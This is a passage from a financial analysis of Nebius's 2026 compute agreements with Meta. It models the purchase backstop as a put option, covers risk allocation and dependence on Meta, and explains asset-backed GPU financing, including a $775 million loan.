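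Meta probably did not give Nebius an unlimited right to take capacity back. Under such a right, Meta would have to pay for the machines when the market was weak and give them up when it was strong, so it could never count on having them for a long project. It seems more likely that Meta keeps each block of capacity it receives for the block's full five-year term. If so, Nebius has to think carefully before it uses the backstop, because it could not sell that block to anyone else until the term ended.

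### No sign of use so far

Nebius gave no indication on its May or August call that it had made Meta buy capacity under the clause. It would have had little reason to. In May Boroditsky said that four or more customers were typically competing for every GPU Nebius brought online, and that most of the capacity due over the following several quarters to a year was already under contract or earmarked for cloud customers. In August Volozh said that Nebius could sell all its 2027 capacity at mid-term prices but was holding some back in the hope of earning more.

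If Nebius holds back capacity in a covered cluster to wait for higher prices, and those prices never come, a literal reading of the filing would let it treat that capacity as unsold and require Meta to buy it. Volozh did not make this connection, and the order might rule it out if it requires Nebius to make reasonable efforts to sell.

The clause may not yet apply to any cluster, because Meta owes nothing for a cluster until it is deployed. In March 2026 Nebius described the covered clusters as "upcoming" and gave no date for any of them. Delays like those Tech.eu reported in November would postpone the start of Meta's obligation if they affect the covered sites.

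Outsiders may have trouble telling when Nebius starts to use the backstop. Meta's two other commitments, the November 2025 contract and the dedicated clusters, should together bring in about $3 billion a year once everything is running. If Nebius later reports much more revenue from Meta than that, the extra could come from the backstop, but it could also come from a new order for some other purpose.

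## What the purchase obligation is worth to Nebius and costs Meta

If Nebius can choose freely between Meta and other customers, the backstop is a put option that Meta has granted it. Nebius can sell to Meta at the agreed price when the market is weak and to other customers when it is strong. The option's value depends mostly on how far the market price of the covered capacity could fall within the five years.

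### The option in numbers

Call the market price of one megawatt of capacity for one year S, and the price Meta has agreed to pay for it K. Nebius sells to whoever pays more, so for each megawatt it earns

max(S, K) = S + max(K − S, 0)

S on the right-hand side is what Nebius would earn without Meta, and max(K − S, 0) is what the backstop adds. If Meta's price is $15 million, the backstop adds nothing when the market price is $22 million and $5 million when it is $10 million.

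The formula assumes that Nebius has full discretion, that K does not move with the market, and that no capacity sits idle between customers. Boroditsky's account supports full discretion, and a fixed K is likely but unconfirmed. Some idle time is unavoidable, so the formula somewhat overstates what Nebius would earn.

It also assumes that Nebius can sell every megawatt at S, but in a real slump some capacity doesn't sell at any reasonable price. Consider a hypothetical case with 100 megawatts and a K of $15 million. In the boom, other customers pay $22 million per megawatt and buy all of the capacity. In the slump, they pay $10 million per megawatt and buy only 60 megawatts.

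| Nebius's revenue for the year | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $2.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Backstop covers only capacity that nobody else rents | $2.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Backstop with full discretion | $2.2 billion | $1.5 billion |

If Nebius has full discretion, it sells all 100 megawatts to Meta in the slump and earns $900 million more than it would have without the backstop. Of this, $600 million comes from the 40 megawatts that would have stood empty, and $300 million from the 60 megawatts that other customers would have rented at $10 million per megawatt. If the contract obliges Nebius to accept those customers, it loses the $300 million but keeps the $600 million, or two-thirds of the benefit in this case.

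Meta pays $1.5 billion in the slump. If it can use the capacity and values each megawatt at the market price of $10 million, it gets $1 billion of value and loses $500 million. Its loss is $400 million smaller than Nebius's gain because 40 megawatts that would have sat idle are now in use. If Meta has no use for the capacity and cannot pass it on, it loses the full $1.5 billion. Nebius gains more than Meta loses whenever the capacity is worth more than $6 million per megawatt to Meta.

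At $15 million per megawatt per year, $15 billion buys 200 megawatts for five years, twice the capacity in the example. In a slump year, the backstop would be worth $1.8 billion to Nebius and cost Meta $1 billion. If one year in four were a slump and Nebius could sell to Meta for just those years, the backstop would be worth an average of $450 million a year to Nebius and cost Meta an average of $250 million a year. The one-in-four chance is made up, and both averages are proportional to it.

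### When to sell to Meta

Nebius probably cannot sell capacity to Meta only for the years when the market is weak. On the most natural reading of the filing, once Meta takes capacity, it keeps it until the five years end. Nebius then has to weigh the higher price it can get from Meta today against the chance that the market recovers.

Nebius can earn more on average by waiting to sell to Meta, even when Meta is already offering more than the market. Suppose a megawatt has three years left, K is $15 million a year and the market price is $12 million a year. In a year the market price will either rise to $20 million or fall to $6 million, with equal probability, and then stay there. If Nebius sells to Meta now, it earns $45 million over the three years. If it waits, it earns $12 million from the market in the first year. Over the remaining two years it earns $40 million from the market if the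 price has risen, or $30 million from Meta if it has fallen. The average total from waiting is $47 million.

The break-even point in this example is a market price of $10 million. Below that, Nebius gives up too much in the first year, so it should sell to Meta at once. An empty cluster earns nothing while Nebius waits, which strengthens the case for selling it to Meta. In the last year, Nebius has no later recovery to wait for, so it should sell to Meta whenever the market price is below $15 million.

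Waiting only makes sense if Nebius rents the capacity out for short periods in the meantime. A customer who signs for all three remaining years at $12 million a year brings in $36 million, $9 million less than Meta would pay. Nebius also couldn't switch later. If Nebius is short of cash, it might also prefer a certain $45 million to waiting for an outcome that could be $42 million or $52 million.

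### Market prices in 2026

At late-2026 prices, Nebius had no reason to sell to Meta. In August, Nebius was getting $20 million to $25 million per megawatt on one- to three-year contracts and negotiating short ones at about twice that. Its Blackwell auction had also cleared 15% above its previous record price and 20% above the prices in the deals it was negotiating at the time.

Prices rose again in the third quarter. An hour on one GPU cost on average over 20% more than in the second quarter, according to *Nebius第三季度GPU小时价格平均上涨逾20% 短期集群价格超过预留价格两倍* (2026), a summary of Nebius's shareholder letter on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. Annual contract value exceeded $25 million per megawatt, up from a range of $20 million to $25 million. The wording also confirms that the August prices were for one year.

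Eastmoney puts the auction price at more than 15% above the *floor* price, whereas the managers in August compared it with Nebius's previous record. Both descriptions are correct if Nebius had set the floor at that record, but they could also refer to different auctions. A price above the floor is weaker evidence of a rising market than a price above the record. Either way, Boroditsky said in August that Nebius was using only a small part of its capacity for the auction and the short-term deals.

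For valuing the backstop, the mid-term price is a better comparison with K than the short-term price. In the third quarter, short-term clusters cost more than twice as much as reserved capacity. But a customer who needs a cluster for six months before releasing a model will then leave, so Nebius would have to find ten such customers to fill the same machines for five years. If the cluster rented for $45 million per megawatt a year but sat empty half the time, Nebius would earn $22.5 million per megawatt a year, about what a mid-term customer was paying in August.

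K, which is not public, determines how far the market would have to fall before Meta's price became attractive. The table shows four possible values for K, ranging from the rough estimate of what Microsoft pays up to the mid-term price in the third quarter. The table assumes that $15 billion is the price of all the covered capacity for the full five years.

| Meta's price per megawatt-year | Capacity covered | Fall from $25 million before Meta pays more | Five-year revenue if others pay $25 million throughout |
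|---|---|---|---|
| $11.6 million | 259 MW | 54% | $32.3 billion |
| $15 million | 200 MW | 40% | $25 billion |
| $20 million | 150 MW | 20% | $18.8 billion |
| $25 million | 120 MW | None | $15 billion |

The highest value for the purchase obligation is unlikely. Nebius and Meta agreed on terms in March, before prices rose in the second and third quarters, and Boroditsky spoke in May of selling the capacity to others at potentially higher prices.

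The relevant price is that of clusters from 2027 as they age, and that price could fall by 40% even while the market for new chips stays strong. If the price of the covered capacity starts at $25 million and drops by 15% a year, it falls below $15 million only in the fifth year, and the backstop adds about $400 million across 200 megawatts. If the price drops by 25% a year, it falls below $15 million by the third year. Nebius would then sell to Meta for the last three years and earn about $2.5 billion more than without the backstop.

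Prices for older Hopper chips were firm in early 2026, which suggests that they will fall slowly or not at all, but the shortage supporting them may not last until 2030.

Meta's price would probably cover the cost of the hardware even if nobody else rented it. In the third quarter, comparable one- to three-year contracts took 19 months to bring in as much revenue as Nebius had invested, down from 22 months, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026), a report on a Russian trade site. At $25 million per megawatt a year, 19 months of revenue is about $40 million per megawatt. Meta would pay that much in 32 months at a K of $15 million, or in 41 months at $11.6 million, both within the 60-month term. This estimate leaves out electricity, staff and interest, and Vera Rubin systems may cost more per megawatt than the equipment behind those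 contracts.

Customers have also started to take on some of the risk that the backstop covers. ServerNews reported that prepayments on qualifying deals came to more than 100% of the related capital expenditure in the third quarter, up from 50% to 60% in the second. If the first customers in a backstop cluster pay on those terms, Nebius will recover its capital expenditure before the machines are running. Meta's obligation would then protect Nebius's later profits more than its original investment.

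### Could the agreement yield more than $27 billion?

Boroditsky claims that the agreement should bring in more than $27 billion in a strong market. That depends on whether the backstop capacity can earn more than $15 billion.

At late-2026 prices, Nebius could easily earn more by selling the backstop capacity to other customers than by selling it to Meta. With 200 megawatts and a K of $15 million per megawatt per year, Meta would pay $15 billion over five years. Other customers paying $25 million would bring in $25 billion. With the $12 billion from the rest of the deal, the total would be $37 billion. The price is unlikely to stay constant as the chips age, but Nebius could still earn more than $15 billion from the backstop capacity. If the price drops by 25% a year and Nebius sells to Meta from the third year, the capacity earns about $17.8 billion. If Nebius never sells to Meta but keeps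 the clusters full, it earns about $15.3 billion at the same falling prices.

If Nebius has full discretion and no idle time, it cannot earn less than $15 billion from this capacity, because it can always get K from Meta. If someone else pays more for any period, the total rises above $27 billion. Idle time is the main thing that could prevent this. If other customers paid $22 million for the first two years and Meta paid $15 million for the last three, Nebius would earn more than the $15 billion only if the clusters were idle for less than about seven and a half of the first 24 months. Late construction need not reduce the total, because Meta's five years start only when the capacity is deployed.

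So the claim is plausible as a revenue forecast but a poor measure of what the agreement is worth. Nebius could rent the same clusters to the same customers at $25 million without any promise from Meta, if it had the money to build them. By the formula above, the backstop adds nothing to revenue in a boom, which is when the total exceeds $27 billion. It contributes directly in a slump, by keeping the total near $27 billion when it would otherwise fall well below that.

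Higher revenue also doesn't mean equally higher profit. Nebius has to find, support and replace many cloud customers to earn the market price, whereas Meta would take whole blocks of capacity.

Volozh made a different argument on the same call in May. According to MarketBeat's *Nebius Group Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), he said that the contract was formally for $27 billion but could be worth more to Nebius because it might help the company borrow to build its shared cloud. This argument is more convincing than the other because it counts only a benefit that Nebius might not otherwise have. It depends on how much lenders will advance against Meta's promise.

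### Why Meta agreed

An investor who grants a put option normally charges for it. In some other AI computing deals, the company that guaranteed a contract received shares in return. Nebius mentions no such payment to Meta in its press release, so Meta presumably got something else.

Meta may have received a lower price on the dedicated capacity. MBI Deep Dives, an investment newsletter, considers this the most likely explanation and guesses that Meta pays noticeably less than current market rates for the $12 billion part. The discount would not have to be large to offset the cost of the backstop. In the invented case with one slump year in four, the full backstop cost Meta an average of $250 million a year. Meta pays about $2.4 billion a year for the dedicated clusters, so a discount of a little over 9% from a price of $2.65 billion would cover that cost.

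No direct evidence supports such a discount, because the price is secret. Even a price below the market rate in May, when the newsletter was published, would not prove one. Market prices rose during 2026, so a contract signed in March at the full market rate would soon have been below it.

There is better evidence that Meta received early access to Vera Rubin in return for the backstop, because Nebius linked the two in its press release. No other public statement by either company ties the backstop to something Meta received. Meta was competing with many other buyers for the first of these systems, and a promise that cost nothing at signing may have been an easy way to get ahead of them. The press release doesn't show whether Nebius would have refused to sell the dedicated clusters without the promise, or would have charged more for them or delivered them later. Meta could also have received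 both a discount and early access.

Meta may also have been confident, as MBI Deep Dives suggests, that it could use whatever capacity it ended up with. Some indirect evidence supports this. Bloomberg reported that Meta was spending heavily on AI, and Volozh said that only a shortage of capacity had limited the size of Meta's first contract with Nebius. But he was describing a seller's market in 2025, and Meta would be most likely to receive backstop capacity in a weak market several years later.

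How useful the capacity would then be to Meta depends on why demand was weak. If investors stopped funding AI start-ups, Nebius could lose many of its customers while Meta still had plenty of work for the machines. Meta would pay more than the market price but would get computing it needed. If newer chips had made the old clusters uncompetitive, or the whole industry had overbuilt, Meta would probably have spare capacity already, and its loss would be much closer to the full amount it paid.

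Such confidence explains why Meta might consider the obligation cheap, but not why Meta wanted it. The backstop is a poor way for Meta to secure computing, because Meta gets no capacity when it is scarce and may get a lot when it is plentiful. A company that only wanted another $15 billion of computing would have asked for dedicated clusters. Meta may have asked and been turned down because Nebius wanted to keep the capacity for its cloud customers. It seems more likely that the backstop was part of the price of the dedicated capacity, and that Meta thought it could accept the consequences if it ever had to pay.

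### How large the obligation is for Meta

The most Meta could owe, $15 billion, is 11% to 13% of the $115 billion to $135 billion in capital expenditure it planned for 2026. Spread over five years, that is $3 billion a year, or 2.2% to 2.6% of the 2026 plan. In the hypothetical slump, Meta loses $1 billion a year, less than 1% of the plan, by overpaying for capacity it can use.

The comparison gives only a sense of scale, since rent for computing is usually an operating cost rather than capital expenditure. The same money matters far more to Nebius, which expects revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion in 2027, according to ServerNews. A full year of backstop payments would equal about a quarter of that. This difference in size helps explain why the two companies could agree, since Meta can absorb a loss that might put Nebius in serious difficulty.

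Under US accounting rules, a company that promises to buy services normally records the cost as it receives them, rather than recording a debt when it signs. It describes large fixed commitments in the notes to its accounts. A contract that gives the customer control over particular machines may count as a lease, in which case the customer records a liability once it can use them. Meta's dedicated clusters could be leases, as could a backstop cluster that Nebius hands over to Meta for several years.

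Before any handover, the backstop is hard to summarize in a single number. Counting it as a $15 billion commitment would show the most Meta could owe, though Meta may never pay any of it. Leaving it out would omit an obligation that Meta cannot choose to avoid, since only Nebius's sales to other customers reduce it.

Nebius appears not to count the full backstop in its remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue for services it still owes to customers. ServerNews reported that these came to about $37.5 billion at the end of June 2026 and $38.7 billion at the end of September. The Microsoft contract, Meta's first contract and the dedicated capacity add up to at least $32.4 billion, and the four large cloud deals of the second quarter add more than $4 billion. If the full backstop were included, the June figure should have been around $50 billion, even after subtracting the revenue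 Nebius had already earned.

Nebius therefore probably leaves most or all of the backstop out of this figure. That would make sense if Nebius has the right but not the obligation to sell Meta capacity under the backstop, which fits Boroditsky's account of full discretion. The figure is weak evidence, because it would also be lower if the companies had not yet signed some of the orders for dedicated capacity. In August the managers cited a $40 billion backlog, which probably does include part of the backstop. That backlog was larger than the June total even though it covered only investment-grade customers.

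## Which risks pass to Meta and which stay with Nebius

Under the backstop, Meta pays when Nebius has built more capacity than other customers want. The backstop did not help Nebius in November 2026, when customers were waiting for capacity that was not ready.

The table shows who bears each of the main risks. It assumes the readings of the contract that favor Nebius: the price Meta pays is fixed, Nebius chooses when to sell to Meta, and capacity counts as unsold again when a customer leaves.

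| Risk | Dedicated capacity | Backstop capacity | Everything else Nebius builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsold capacity | Meta | Meta, once the cluster is running | Nebius |
| Falling rental prices | Meta, for five years | Meta, below its agreed price | Nebius, as contracts expire |
| Construction delay | Nebius, which also gives Meta a discount | Nebius | Nebius |
| Cost overruns | Nebius | Nebius | Nebius |
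| Equipment failure | Mostly Nebius | Mostly Nebius | Mostly Nebius |
| Chips losing value | Meta for five years, then Nebius | Meta until year five, then Nebius | Nebius |
| Customer default | Nebius, but the customer is Meta | Meta replaces the customer, Nebius bears the unpaid bills | Nebius, less any prepayment |
| No renewal after year five | Nebius | Nebius | Nebius |

Cost overruns stay with Nebius because Meta's price probably doesn't depend on what a cluster costs to build. At an assumed price of $15 million per megawatt a year, Meta would pay $75 million per megawatt over five years. Recent payback times suggest Nebius spends about $40 million to build a megawatt, which leaves $35 million for electricity, staff, interest and profit. If construction costs 20% more than planned, that falls to $27 million. Data center contracts often pass electricity costs on to the customer, so Meta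 may bear some of the risk of higher electricity prices, but the terms are not public.

When equipment fails, the manufacturer's warranty may pay for the repair but usually not for the lost rent. Nebius described the backstop in its press release as covering "additional available compute capacity", so it probably couldn't sell Meta the capacity of a cluster that doesn't work.

Meta's commitment only partly covers customer default. Suppose a start-up rents a backstop cluster for $14 million a month and then stops paying, and Nebius needs four months to end the contract and clear the machines. During those months the capacity is arguably still sold, so Meta would owe nothing and Nebius would lose $56 million in rent, unless the customer had paid in advance. Meta's obligation would start only once the machines are cleared.

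After five years, Nebius has to find new customers for aging chips, and many of its long contracts end at about the same time. Meta's first contract and Microsoft's end around 2031, and Meta's dedicated orders end in 2032. Together they will bring in about $6.5 billion a year once everything is running, about half the revenue Nebius expects for 2027. If the market is weak in those two years, Nebius will have to replace most of that income at low prices, and by then the backstop will also be ending.

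### How much of a slump the backstop would absorb

The backstop probably covers only 120 to 260 megawatts. With the dedicated capacity, the whole deal comes to perhaps 220 to 460 megawatts, while ServerNews puts the power Nebius has under contract at 4,000 megawatts. Most of that power has no data center yet, but it indicates roughly how much Nebius hopes to build without Meta's protection.

The 1,000 megawatts that Nebius plans to add in 2027 make a fairer comparison. Suppose 150 of them are dedicated to Meta, 200 are under the backstop, and 650 have no protection. As in the earlier example, cloud customers pay $22 million per megawatt a year in a boom and $10 million in a slump, when they rent only 60% of the machines. Meta pays $15 million. Assume also that the slump hits after the first contracts have ended, and that Nebius can sell Meta all 200 megawatts under the backstop.

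| Annual revenue | Boom | Slump, no backstop | Slump, with backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated capacity (150 MW) | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Backstop capacity (200 MW) | $4.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Other capacity (650 MW) | $14.3 billion | $3.9 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Total | $21.1 billion | $7.5 billion | $9.3 billion |

Without the backstop, revenue falls by $13.6 billion. The backstop makes up $1.8 billion (13%) of that. This amount could still determine whether Nebius can pay its lenders, but most of the lost revenue comes from clusters that Meta never promised to buy.

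### The delays of November 2026

On November 12, Nebius reported more revenue for the third quarter than analysts had expected. But it now expected 2026 revenue at the low end of its $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion range, because some data center capacity that other companies were building for it had been delayed to the first half of 2027. The delayed capacity included later phases of the New Jersey project, according to ServerNews. FinanzNachrichten.de's *Nebius - warum die Aktie fällt* (2026) reported that the shares fell just under 17% that day.

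*DA Davidson Slashes Nebius Group* (Prior, 2026) reports that in August, when Nebius's managers said the New Jersey project was on track, the investment firm DA Davidson cut its price target for the shares from $250 to $175 because of construction delays there.

The backstop does not protect Nebius if a data center is late or never finished, because Meta owes nothing for a cluster until it is running. If a backstop cluster is late, Nebius waits longer for any money from Meta while paying interest on chips it has already bought.

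It is not publicly known whether the delays affected any cluster meant for Meta. The capacity from Meta's first contract has been running since February 2026, so it did not depend on the delayed buildings. The only delayed project that ServerNews names is in New Jersey, where Nebius serves Microsoft. The sites for the March 2026 deal are secret, and Nebius could have planned to use some of the late buildings for its first deliveries to Meta in early 2027. Even if it did not, Nebius now has to install the delayed capacity in the same months as Meta's first clusters, possibly with the same staff.

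Nebius's managers stressed that the contracts tied to the delayed capacity remained in force, which means the revenue is mostly late rather than lost. That doesn't rule out discounts for late delivery. Customers might also be more willing to cancel over a delay in a weaker market than in November 2026, when they would have had to look for other capacity during a shortage, probably at a higher price.

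The fall in the share price is a poor measure of what the delays cost. The low end of the revenue range is only $200 million, or about 6%, below the middle. Investors may have feared further delays, but Nebius also raised its spending forecasts the same day. Morgan Stanley stayed neutral on the shares, citing both the difficulty of building and installing capacity and the pressure to finance it, according to 金融界's *AI算力需求强劲难掩数据中心交付延迟风险 大摩维持Nebius(NBIS.US)“持股观望”评级及144美元目标价* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. Even so, the bank's target of $144 was about 12% above that day's closing price of $128.64.

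### Dependence on Meta

Nebius moves demand risk to Meta, but in doing so it replaces the risk of many customers leaving with the risk of trouble from one very large customer. In June 2026, Kataria put Nebius's long-term agreements at more than $45 billion. Microsoft's contract and the two with Meta make up nearly all of that. Meta accounts for 63% of the three contracts' combined value if the full backstop is counted, and 46% if it is excluded.

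Nebius has become less dependent on Meta since then. It signed more than $4 billion of large cloud contracts in the second quarter, and ServerNews reported more than $12 billion of new contracts since the start of the third quarter. If none of these are with Meta, Meta's share without the backstop has fallen to about 31%.

One reply to the objection is that Meta is much more likely to pay than the customers it stands in for. A hundred start-ups are safer than Meta only if they don't all fail together, and they could well do so, because many depend on the same investors' enthusiasm for AI. Another reply is that Nebius is free to sell the backstop capacity to others, so it needn't depend on Meta for that part.

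The freedom to sell elsewhere is worth most in a boom, when Nebius depends least on Meta. In the example above, Meta provides 11% of the revenue from the new capacity in the boom and 58% in the slump. In the slump, Nebius would be relying mainly on Meta's credit, which is strong, but it would also be in a weak bargaining position. Meta might, for example, ask for a lower price in return for renewing its dedicated clusters, and Nebius could find it hard to refuse a customer that provided more than half of that revenue.

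### Would Meta pay in a slump?

Nebius is most likely to use the backstop when AI companies in general want less computing, and Meta might then want less of it too. Some evidence of this problem had already appeared by the summer of 2026. *Meta's alleged turn from AI buyer to seller raises new questions* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that Meta was interested in selling excess computing capacity. Those reports pushed down the shares of several AI infrastructure companies.

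*Why Meta's AI strategy sparked a market misread* (Liang, 2026) argued that investors were wrong to treat Meta's situation as a warning about the whole industry. That seems right for mid-2026, when Nebius had more demand than it could serve. If only Meta has too much capacity, Nebius has little to worry about, since it can sell the backstop clusters to others. Nebius would be in danger if Meta and the cloud customers had too much capacity at the same time.

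If Meta starts selling computing, it could both help and hurt Nebius. Meta could sell backstop capacity it didn't need, provided the contract allows resale, so it would have less reason to try to get out of the deal. But it would also compete with Nebius for the same customers. In a slump, Meta could resell capacity it had bought from Nebius at prices low enough to make it harder for Nebius to fill its other clusters.

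Nebius wrote in the filing that Meta "is obligated to purchase" the unsold capacity, so Meta can't refuse just because it has changed its mind about AI. Meta could also easily afford the purchase. But the events that would let Meta terminate the agreement are not public, and they could matter a great deal.

There is no sign that Meta may cancel its obligation for a fee, and Nebius would have had good reason to refuse such a right, because it would make the backstop weakest in the worst slump. Suppose that other customers leave after two years, with $9 billion of Meta's obligation left, and that Meta may cancel at any time by paying 40% of what it still owes, or $3.6 billion. If the capacity is worth $6 billion to Meta, Meta stays, because it loses $3 billion by buying the capacity, which is less than the fee. If Meta has no use for the capacity, it pays the fee and leaves, and Nebius gets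 $3.6 billion instead of $9 billion.

Meta more likely has the right to leave if Nebius seriously breaks the contract. It might overlook a late cluster or a month of poor service during a boom, when it needs the machines, but in a slump it would check the service reports more carefully for grounds to leave. The construction and equipment risks that stay with Nebius could therefore bring back some of the demand risk that Nebius thought it had passed to Meta.

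Even a weak legal argument might help Meta if Nebius can't afford to wait for a court ruling. With all the backstop capacity empty, each month of a dispute would hold up $250 million, and Nebius might settle for less than it was owed. But Meta rents and borrows on a large scale, and other suppliers and lenders would ask for tougher terms if it became known for avoiding its commitments. Judging by its incentives, Meta would probably pay, perhaps after some bargaining, but the published terms can't settle the question.

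### Does the protection encourage overbuilding?

The backstop creates some moral hazard, because a company that keeps its profits while someone else covers its losses has a reason to take more risk.

Suppose one megawatt costs Nebius $60 million over five years, with $40 million for construction and $20 million (an invented figure) for running costs and interest. At the prices in the slump example, the megawatt earns $110 million if the boom lasts all five years and $30 million if the slump does. Without a backstop, Nebius makes money on average as long as the chance of a slump is below about 63%, though a cautious company would want much better odds. With the backstop, Meta pays $75 million in the slump, so Nebius makes a $15 million profit even if the slump is certain.

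Nebius has much less reason to worry about demand for the clusters that Meta has agreed to cover. But it can't get more protection by building more, because the agreement specifies the clusters and limits the total to $15 billion. Nebius bears all the risk of any capacity it builds beyond them. It also bears the cost of building too fast, since it carries the risk of delays, overruns and what the chips will be worth after five years.

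The indirect effect could be larger. Volozh said in the press release that Nebius was securing large contracts "to accelerate the build-out and growth of our core AI cloud business". If Meta's promise helps Nebius raise money for other clusters, total building could grow by much more than the backstop covers. A company with a guaranteed minimum income from some clusters may also feel safer holding back capacity in others to wait for higher prices, as Nebius was doing in August.

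It would be hard to show that any of this has happened. Nebius has spent far more since March than it planned, but it would probably have done so anyway, with prices rising and customers competing for GPUs. The large third-quarter prepayments would also be surprising if Nebius were building without regard to demand. A better test would be whether Nebius keeps building at the same pace once prepayments shrink and prices start to fall.

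## How Nebius can borrow against the contract

Nebius will earn no revenue from Meta's dedicated capacity until 2027, and Meta may never pay anything under the backstop. Nebius can raise money sooner if banks will lend against these two commitments.

Such loans, called asset-backed financing, are secured on particular assets, here computing equipment and the customer payments it earns. Nebius already planned to borrow this way when it signed with Microsoft in September 2025. Two months later, Volozh told shareholders that asset-backed loans would be one of at least three sources of funding for growth, alongside corporate debt and equity, according to Capital Brief's *Neocloud Nebius inks USD3b deal with Meta, posts soaring Q3 sales*.

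### How such a loan works

The details vary, but a typical loan of this kind goes through these steps:

1. The company sets up a subsidiary for one cluster or group of clusters. The subsidiary owns the machines and holds the customer contract.
2. Banks lend to the subsidiary and take security over the machines, the contract and the subsidiary's bank accounts. If the subsidiary defaults, the banks can take control of all of these.
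3. The customer pays its monthly fee into an account that the banks control. The money covers the cluster's running costs first, then the interest and repayments on the loan. The parent company gets what is left.
4. The loan shrinks with every repayment and reaches zero some months before the customer contract ends.

The last step means the banks don't have to guess what used chips will be worth. The Next Web's *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs* compares the method to the way airlines borrow against aircraft, but notes that the industry has not yet had to test its assumptions about the value of used GPUs. A bank can sell a seized five-year-old airliner in an established market, but it is less sure what a five-year-old GPU cluster would sell for, so it would much rather be repaid by then.

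### Why the customer's credit matters most

A bank that makes an ordinary loan to Nebius has to judge whether the whole company can still pay in five years, and Nebius had an operating loss of almost $600 million in 2025. With an asset-backed loan, the customer's fees repay the bank. If the rest of Nebius failed, the subsidiary would still own the machines, and the customer would still owe its fees as long as someone kept the cluster running. The interest rate therefore depends more on the customer's credit than on Nebius's.

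Nebius's condition still matters to the banks because it runs the cluster. If its engineers left, service could get bad enough for the customer to pay less or terminate the contract. The banks could hire another operator, but that takes time, and few companies can run a large AI cluster well. The banks will therefore charge Nebius a higher interest rate than they would charge the customer, but a lower one than they would charge Nebius without the contract.

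### How much a cluster can support

Lenders base the size of a loan on the cash a cluster is expected to produce, and lend less than that cash could repay in case something goes wrong. If they require 1.4 times cover, the cluster has to produce $1.40 after running costs for every dollar it owes them that year. That cash could then fall by 28% and still cover the payments.

With equal payments at the end of each year, the formula is

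loan = (C ÷ d) × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

C is the yearly cash after running costs, d is the lenders' required ratio of that cash to debt payments, r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. C ÷ d gives the yearly payment to the lenders. The rest of the formula, the annuity factor, converts those payments into the amount Nebius can borrow today.

This example uses an invented cluster that earns $75 million a year, after running costs, for five years. The lenders' terms are also invented, except for the 6.8% interest rate, which is The Next Web's estimate of the rate on Nebius's first loan of this kind.

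| | Strong buyer | No strong buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash after running costs | $75 million | $75 million |
| Required cover | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Yearly payment to lenders | $53.6 million | $37.5 million |
| Interest rate | 6.8% | 12% |
| Loan | $221 million | $135 million |

The strong buyer adds $86 million to the loan, mostly because lenders accept lower cover. If they kept the rate at 12% but accepted 1.4 times cover, the loan would be $193 million. If they cut the rate to 6.8% but still asked for 2 times cover, it would be $155 million.

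The amount lenders will provide also depends on the length of the loan. The table assumes a loan that runs for the full five years, but lenders who wanted repayment a year before the contract ended would lend $182 million for the cluster with the strong buyer.

Suppose the cluster costs $270 million to build. Nebius has to put in $49 million of its own money with the strong buyer and a five-year loan, or $135 million without such a buyer. With $1 billion of its own money, it could build about 20 such clusters in the first case and 7 in the second. For a company that can sell everything it builds but is short of capital, this could matter more than the lower interest bill. Nebius would also have much more debt for each dollar of its own money.

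### The $775 million loan of July 2026

Nebius (2026) announced its first loan of this kind on July 17, 2026. It borrowed about $775 million, secured by GPU equipment already in use and payments from one investment-grade customer. The loan matures on October 31, 2030, and its interest rate is 2.50 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for the cost of borrowing dollars overnight against US government debt.

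The Japanese bank MUFG structured and underwrote the loan. ABN AMRO, Bank of America, Deutsche Bank, HSBC, Citi, Crédit Agricole, ING, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs also took part. Nebius described the loan as "significantly oversubscribed", meaning lenders offered much more than Nebius wanted to borrow.

The Next Web's estimate of 6.8% implies that SOFR was about 4.3%. On the August call, Nebius's finance chief, Dado Alonso, called the interest rate "mid-single-digit", which suggests something nearer 5% or 6%, so one of the two descriptions is probably imprecise. The interest rate moves with SOFR, and each percentage point of change raises or lowers Nebius's annual interest by up to $7.75 million unless it has fixed the rate through a separate contract.

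Nebius pays less interest on the convertible notes it sold in March 2026, at 1.25% and 2.625%, than on the July loan, but the notes can convert into new shares and dilute existing shareholders. The loan carries no such risk, according to The Energy Mag's *Nebius Group Secures $775 Million Debt Facility for AI Cloud Infrastructure*. It also runs for more than four years, while Nebius's larger, $3.5 billion secured credit line from Citi, obtained in October, is short-term, according to FinanzNachrichten.de.

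Nebius took out the July loan after building the cluster. The contract was in its "servicing phase", so Nebius could spend the money on capacity for its cloud customers. In this way, a long contract with a safe payer can finance the shared cloud. But the loan doesn't show that banks would lend on similar terms during construction, when Nebius needs the money most.

Nebius wrote in the announcement that the loan and the cash flows from the customer contract together cover more than 100% of the capital expenditure on the equipment. If this means all the cash over the life of the contract, it counts some money twice, because Nebius repays the loan out of those cash flows. Any reasonably profitable contract would cover the expenditure over its life without a loan. The claim would be more informative if it included only cash that Nebius had already received, such as prepayments, but Nebius did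 not specify.

### Who the customer probably is

Nebius did not name the customer, but the evidence points to Meta's first contract, worth about $3 billion, from November 2025. Nebius had all the capacity for it running by early February 2026, which fits a contract in its servicing phase. The same announcement confirms that Microsoft was still waiting for some of its tranches in July. Deliveries under the March 2026 agreement with Meta had not begun.

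The maturity date also fits. Nebius brought the capacity for Meta's first contract online between November 2025 and early February 2026, so five years of service should end between late 2030 and early 2031. A loan maturing in October 2030 would end shortly before that.

The evidence isn't conclusive. Nebius could have put some finished Microsoft tranches into a separate subsidiary and described them as their own contract, or the customer could be an investment-grade company that Nebius has never named.

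If the customer is Meta, the loan is fairly small relative to the contract. At 6.8% interest, equal monthly payments from the end of July 2026 until maturity would be about $17.5 million, while Meta's fees average $50 million a month. If running costs were $15 million a month, the remaining $35 million would cover the loan payments twice, compared with 1.4 times in the invented example.

The banks may have been careful with a first loan. Meta may also have paid part of its fees in advance, which would leave less for the banks to collect. If it prepaid a fifth of every month's fee, $25 million a month would remain after running costs, and the cover would be 1.4 times. Nebius has not published the repayment schedule, so the monthly payments could also be lower, with a large final one in October 2030.

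### Borrowing against a promise Nebius hopes not to use

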